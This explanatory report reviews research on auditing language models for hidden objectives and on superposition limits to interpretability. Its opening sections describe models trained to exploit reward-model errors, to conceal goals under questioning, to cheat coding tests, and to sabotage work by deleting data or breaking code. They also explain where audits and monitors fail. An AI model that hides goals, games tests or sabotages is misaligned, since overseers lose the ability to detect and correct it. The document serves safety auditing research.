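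Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Further training taught it to hide the objective when questioned.

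Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to the model itself and to a sample of its training data, as a developer's own auditors would. The fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. Only the first three teams found the objective.

The successful teams all identified the planted objective by finding the small set of training documents about reward models. Successful teams also used aggressive prompting to make the model reveal what it knew. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder and found latents that were highly active on those documents, but Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search, using an embedding model to look for documents with related meanings, could have done the same job. In a later study, in which the researchers already knew the objective, some other uses of the autoencoder beat the simpler search.

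The fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so we can't tell from this game how much looking inside the model helped and how much the data did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) emphasizes the data, and the embedding search also suggests that the data was important. The result can't rank the techniques either, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

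### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). After they trained it to conceal its objective, prompting almost never revealed it. The model did not disclose the objective even to an automated questioner that had been given the answer. Asking it to write the user's next message, which had occasionally revealed the original model's objective, also failed.

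The researchers then turned to a published sparse autoencoder for the ordinary Llama model. Its training data did not include the planted documents, whereas the original game used an autoencoder trained on them. They summed each latent's activity on the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the top 20 latents. One of these was active where the model exploited a supposed error, for instance by giving needless decimal places, recommending films or urging users to vote. It was also active on the documents describing those errors.

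This is good evidence that the model's internals contained a trace of the objective when its answers did not. It is much less clear whether an auditor would have recognised that trace. In the original Llama model, the latent was polysemantic and responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to text about machine learning. The researchers knew what the latent was supposed to explain. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team.

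### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied that question on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

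With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts, and raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model, which was selectively hostile to AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose latents pointed the agent towards AI governance. But with tools that only prompted the model, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

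In another case, the agent failed to use a relevant lead from the autoencoder. The model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests, and the active latents included one for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never one that exposed the cheating. A better investigator might have succeeded, so this failure is as much evidence of the agent's limits as of the autoencoder's.

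The set-up also limits what the result can show about dictionaries in general. The tool showed the agent the 50 most active latents at each token on a fixed set of generic prompts, after another model had discarded the positions where those latents had no common theme. The agent could easily have missed a latent that became active only in an unusual situation, or one that mattered despite weak activity.

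### Catching saboteurs from transcripts

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations and coding tasks with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

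The human auditor classified all five correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs more than a 97% chance of being one. The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of them. The agent had usually flagged the evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it by averaging over thousands of transcripts that also contained other odd behaviour. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

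So the decisive evidence came from what the models did and wrote, and the auditor could catch them without a list of features. This was possible because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if it makes only small, plausible mistakes, or if it behaves well whenever it detects a test.

### Planted and unplanted goals

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise unprompted. In the 2025 game, the model's objective depended on fictional facts stated in a small set of documents, and finding those documents led the teams to the objective. A goal that arose from ordinary training might not depend on any such documents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow extra training also tends to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. A goal that emerged more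 gradually could be spread more widely across them.

Planted objectives may be harder to find in one respect, because researchers train these models specifically to resist questioning, and a model with a goal of its own might not conceal it as well. Nobody knows whether these differences make planted objectives easier or harder to find overall.

The planting method alone makes a large difference to how often audits succeed. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. The average was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. At a detection rate of 22%, an audit that found nothing would lower the 10% suspicion in the earlier example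 only to about 8%.

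## Whether larger or differently trained models escape superposition

If superposition disappeared in large enough models, developers could simply wait for larger models. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would go away with scale, affect a constant fraction of the represented features, or increase. The answer depends on how often each feature occurs and how much it matters to the loss, which is hard to measure without a list of the features.

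Scale can both reduce and increase superposition. A wider layer has more dimensions, so it can give more features a dimension of their own and store the rest with less overlap. But a larger model also learns things that a smaller one leaves out, and these tend to be rare. For example, a small model may store facts about Paris but not the streets of a provincial town. Rare features are seldom active together, so the model can pack more of them into the same number of dimensions.

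A larger model can give some features their own neurons while keeping others in superposition. Elhage and colleagues expect that any given feature would get its own neuron in a large enough model, provided that some features matter more than others. But they also think that arbitrarily large models could keep a large fraction of their features in superposition, because larger models keep adding rarer features. A feature that is active only when a model detects a chance to avoid oversight would be rare. It would probably still share dimensions in models far larger than those needed to give a common feature, such as "this text is in French", its own dimension.

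### How many features fit in a layer

Compressed sensing gives a limit on the packing. Suppose a layer stores n features, each active with probability p, so that about k = np are active at once. To recover them all, the width m must be at least of the order of k ln(n/k). Substituting np for k gives

m ≥ C · n · p · ln(1/p)

where C is a constant that the theory does not pin down. Elhage and colleagues show that this applies to their storage model, under a technical condition on its weights, because anyone could use an accurate version of the model as a compressed-sensing algorithm. With C set to 1, the limits are:

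| How often each feature is active | Most features per dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 input in 20 | 7 |
| 1 input in 100 | 22 |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 145 |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 72,000 |

For a fixed p, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width, even though the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. This is because, if every feature is equally common, adding features means more are active at once, and their interference adds up. Widening a layer therefore does not by itself raise the limit on features per dimension, but adding rarer features does.

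These are upper limits, and a trained network may stay far below them. Elhage and colleagues hoped that the very large limit for rare features was an artefact of the proof.

The limit also assumes that the decoder can be any algorithm, including a slow one that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations. But a model's next layer has to start from weighted sums, and such linear readouts need the nearly quadratic width mentioned earlier. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a width on the order of k² ln n is enough for up to k active features, and that nearly that much is necessary.

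The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all k active features has the same sign. Keeping each overlap below ε/k keeps the total error below ε. Random directions overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow with the square of k. The proof also shows that no other arrangement does much better, even if the network reads a feature along a different direction from the one it writes. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not help much either.

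So the model works under a tighter limit than an inspector who knows the directions and can run a slower decoder. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not help the inspector find the directions. The k² limit is also a worst-case limit, and a model that tolerates occasional errors can work with less width.

An invented example shows how the two effects of scale might balance. Let the frequency of a feature be proportional to 1 divided by its rank, as word frequencies roughly are, and let an average input activate 10 of the million most common features. Now extend the same curve to a billion features:

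| Features stored | Active at once, on average | Width for the best decoder | Width for a linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 1,380 |
| 1 billion | 14.8 | 267 | 4,540 |

The table leaves out the unknown constants and treats the average number of active features as the maximum, so only the growth down each column means much. Representing a thousand times as many features takes about 2.3 times the width with the best decoder and 3.3 times with a linear readout. If real features followed a curve like this and larger models kept learning the rare ones, the number of features per dimension could rise several hundredfold.

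Computing a feature takes more resources than storing it, which might slow the growth of superposition as models get wider. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that must be able to compute any task in a certain family, such as an arbitrary list of ANDs between pairs of features. With fixed depth and precision, the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as m²/ln m, where m is the network's width, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with m. This cap still leaves room for more superposition, since doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the permitted outputs per dimension by a factor of about 1.8. The cap applies to networks that must handle the whole family of tasks, and a particular task may need far fewer resources.

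### What larger models show

Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 that larger Pythia models used fewer neurons to represent a feature on average. Some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and others changed little. Removing a single neuron for a context such as French text also did much less damage in the largest models than in the smallest. The larger models may have had other neurons that carried the same information, or other ways to predict French text. In either case, the test is weak evidence of how many features share dimensions. The context features were also common, and extra width should help common features first.

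In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the 2022 storage model with features of unequal frequency, varying width and feature frequency separately. They controlled how much superposition formed with weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. With enough weight decay, the model stored only the most common features, and its loss depended mainly on the total frequency of the features it dropped. When they reversed the decay so that short feature directions grew, the model stored nearly all the features. Its loss then fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency curves, because the average squared overlap between directions in m dimensions is about 1/m.

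Squared overlaps between token directions fall roughly as 1/m in the output heads of four families of open language models, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. This is consistent with the loss exponent given earlier. It suggests that larger models still use superposition, though with less interference between each pair of tokens.

However, whether larger models escape superposition cannot be determined from the head alone. Developers fix the number of tokens in advance, so widening the model lowers the number of tokens per dimension, and a head wider than its vocabulary would not need superposition at all. The number of features inside the model is not fixed, and a larger model might add rare ones. The head therefore shows the benefit of extra width but not the effect of those added features.

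Smaller overlaps would still help an inspector who already knows which direction to watch. In the earlier alarm example, widening the layer from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions would halve the noise. With the threshold at 0.5, false alarms would fall from about 690 per true case to fewer than one per 10,000 true cases. The gain would disappear if the wider model also had 400 features active at once instead of 100. It also depends on the overlaps being random.

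Scale could make a known deception feature easier to monitor, because the noise in its reading depends on how many features are active together. It could also make a complete list of features harder to obtain, because the length of that list depends on how many features the model has learned.

A model's width also grows more slowly than its parameter count. Using figures for the Chinchilla family of language models, Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters rises as width to the power 2.52, so a model with ten times the parameters would be only about 2.5 times as wide. They also note that developers seem to have scaled models from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mostly by adding depth.

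### Training a model to avoid superposition

Developers could instead try to prevent superposition during training, which is easy in the toy models. Elhage and colleagues suggest adding a penalty λ‖h‖₁ to the loss, which grows with the total size of the hidden activations. With this penalty, keeping a feature below a certain importance raises the loss more than it lowers it, especially if the feature is spread over several neurons. The toy models switch abruptly between having superposition and not having it, so strong enough pressure may remove it completely.

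Removing superposition raises the loss, because the model can no longer represent some useful features. A model with superposition probably performs like a much larger model without it. Reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss, because training settles at a level where small changes in either direction make no difference to it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a slight reduction might make the remaining overlapping features easier to recover. They also think a weak model without superposition would be useful for research, because its features could serve as ground truth for studying ordinary models.

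Removing superposition may also slow training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to imitate a fixed target, with 1,024 input features and up to 1,024 dimensions. In one setting without superposition, their theory predicts that the loss falls with training time t roughly as t to the power −0.09. When they forced the features into fewer dimensions, the exponent was close to −1. The tenfold advantage they describe refers to this difference in exponents. If both trends continued, halving the loss would require doubling the training time with superposition and multiplying it by about 2,000 without it.

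That comparison probably overstates how much preventing superposition slows training. Only the networks with superposition had a bias and a ReLU at the output, and the exponent near −1 appeared only with these additions. The loss fell at this faster rate only in the middle of training, after which the narrow layer limited how far it could fall.

Developers have a commercial reason to encourage superposition. Liu and colleagues suggest that doing so during training could let smaller models match larger ones. Developers commonly use ordinary weight decay, but it does not seem to prevent superposition, since language models still show it strongly in their output heads.

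#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model might have less reason to share neurons between features, because it can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. It divides its neurons into blocks, called experts, and runs only a few experts on each token. For example, neurons for German text need not run on French text.

Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a model that uses compute only for active neurons. Such a model could split a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature without using more compute, except on inputs where several of those features are active, and on those inputs sharing a neuron would have caused interference anyway. Real mixture-of-experts models activate neurons in whole blocks, so they save less compute. The argument is a reason to expect less superposition in these models, but it doesn't show that they have none. Splitting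 also increases the total number of neurons, so an inspector would have more to interpret, even if each one were less polysemantic.

#### Adversarial training and dropout

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on adversarial examples. If interference helps cause these examples, the training should push a network to reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested that prediction on small image classifiers in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the classifiers' activations and calculated the number of "effective features" from how evenly the total activity was spread over the latents.

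Adversarial training raised the number of effective features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, but lowered the number by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on network width. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. These were small image classifiers, so the results don't justify assuming the same pattern in language models. If it did carry over, adversarial training could increase superposition in the models with spare capacity.

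In another experiment, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the count by up to half, but accuracy also fell. The effect was weaker in larger networks. Bereska and colleagues think dropout forces the network to store each feature on several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. The neurons could then remain polysemantic even as superposition falls.

Their count of effective features is also a poor guide to deception features, because it gives rare features little weight. A network with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones if most are seldom active. A training method could therefore halve the count and leave a rare deception feature as entangled as before.

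#### Sparse weights

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described language models in which they had forced most weights to be zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many neurons. For several simple tasks, the researchers could isolate small circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. Forcing weights to zero addresses the problem of tracing circuits more directly than an activation penalty does, because it removes most of the connections an inspector would have to sort through.

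Sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A language model with 100 billion parameters has several thousand times as many. A developer might still use a sparse model to study how deception could work in a small network, but that would not let them certify the model that customers use.

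### What a full list would cost

If training isn't changed to prevent superposition, researchers have to find the overlapping feature directions afterwards. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be a major engineering problem. For a very large model, they imagined starting with millions of neurons and billions of tokens and looking for perhaps a thousand or more times as many features as neurons, which would mean billions of features.

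The large dictionaries of 2024 fell well short of a full map of a model's concepts. OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with their dictionary's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute, so the dictionary had lost a good deal of what the model used. They suggested that a full map for a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents.

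Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet found that it could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that doing so in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

Large autoencoders need so much compute partly because of the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder with N latents on a layer of width m has about 2Nm weights. For just one layer of 4,096 dimensions, as in the earlier examples, 34 million latents would need about 280 billion weights, and a billion latents would need over 8 trillion.

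Rare features also need more data. A feature that is active on one token in a billion appears only about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens, and an autoencoder may need many examples to learn a latent for it. If the feature is active only in situations missing from the data, more of the same data will not reveal it. At one minute per latent, a person working without a break would then need about 65 years to read the results for 34 million latents, so other AI models would have to do most of the reading.

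Researchers also cannot tell from a dictionary whether it is complete. They can test it on concepts they can name and count, as with the London boroughs, but that test does not measure how many unnamed features are missing.
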